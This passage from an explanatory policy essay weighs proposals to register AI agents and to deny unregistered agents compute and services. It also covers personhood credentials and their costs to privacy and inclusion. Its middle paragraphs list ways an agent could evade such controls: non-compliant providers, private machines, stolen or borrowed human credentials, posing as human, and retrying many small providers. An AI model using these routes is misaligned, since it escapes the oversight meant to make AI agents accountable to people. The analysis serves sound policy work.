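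The Substack essay discusses a similar idea from Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship sailing under no country's flag. The law would presume that an unregistered agent was acting unlawfully, and any provider that followed the rules could refuse to serve it. Computing power is an obvious place to start, because an AI can't run without it and a few firms own much of the supply.

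soniafpearson concedes that a determined agent could stay outside the system. It could find a provider that ignores the rules, run on privately owned machines, use stolen credentials or pay a person to open an account. The rule would mainly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". It might still be worthwhile, since life outside becomes more expensive with every provider that complies.

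How much refusal hinders an AI depends on how many sellers there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of sellers in every trade don't check their customers. As with formation agents, an AI could keep asking small cloud providers until one accepted it, which would take about 20 attempts on average. In a trade with only four sellers, there is an 81% chance that all four check, in which case the AI couldn't buy from any of them, however often it tried. Refusal would therefore work best for goods that few companies sell, such as the most advanced chips.

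An AI could also claim to be human. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, people who buy things for themselves would face no new checks, so a seller would ask for a registration only if it knew that the customer was an AI. To prevent this, sellers would have to ask every customer for proof, such as an A-corp registration from agents or a personhood credential from people. An AI could then borrow a person's credential. None of these schemes can prevent a person from helping an AI, although each can make the AI depend on that help.

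Countries may also disagree about what counts as a registered agent. In mid-2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies, while several American states have considered bills to deny AI legal personhood. If one country registered companies with no human owner, sellers elsewhere would have to decide whether to accept them. Arbel and colleagues expect international agreement to be necessary eventually, and hope large economies will set a standard for others to follow.

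### Exclusion and privacy

Stricter systems of this kind can seriously harm innocent people. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that being flagged as suspicious can mean anything from a minor inconvenience to losing access to financial services. When banks share their suspicions, one bank's mistake can affect how other banks treat the customer. The EU's rule that each firm must make its own assessment reduces this danger, but a busy compliance officer may still find it easier to turn the customer away.

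Personhood credentials could shut out people who have no documents, cannot travel to an office or have good reason to avoid the authorities. If 2% of a country's 50 million adults could not get a credential and most websites required one, a million people would lose access to those websites. An AI would need only one person to lend it a credential. Adler and colleagues recognise that access must be fair and that issuers and websites could gain too much power. Having several issuers helps with both problems, but it also lets one person hold more accounts.

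A central store of payment records is also a valuable target, and BIS warns that criminals, hostile states or a bank's own staff might try to break into it or corrupt it. Encryption reduces the risk, but anyone who obtains the key may still be able to identify the customers.

Agent registration would reduce privacy, because a number that lets the police follow one A-corp from the cloud provider to the supplier would also let businesses follow anyone who shops through an AI agent. A pharmacy and a bookshop, for example, could compare what the same A-corp had bought from each of them. Arbel and colleagues say that sellers would not normally learn who is behind an A-corp, just as a shop that accepts a credit card relies on the bank to know who the cardholder is. That is hard to reconcile with putting changes of ownership on the public record, where a seller could look them up.

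One compromise would be for users to show each seller a different pseudonym, but let a court order the issuer to reveal which pseudonyms belong to the same user. This would preserve most people's privacy from businesses and still allow investigations. The designers of personhood credentials deliberately rule this out, because a system that can link accounts for a court can also link them for a repressive government or a thief with access to the records. Adler and colleagues fear that without a private alternative, institutions will respond to AI-driven deception by tying people's legal identities to everything they do online.

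The case for letting courts link pseudonyms is strongest when the police are investigating a serious crime and already have a suspect account. The police could start with the laboratory company's account at the supplier and find the account at the cloud provider, if the AI had used the same credential for both. But a court would normally want evidence before ordering this, and each firm's records would still show an ordinary customer.
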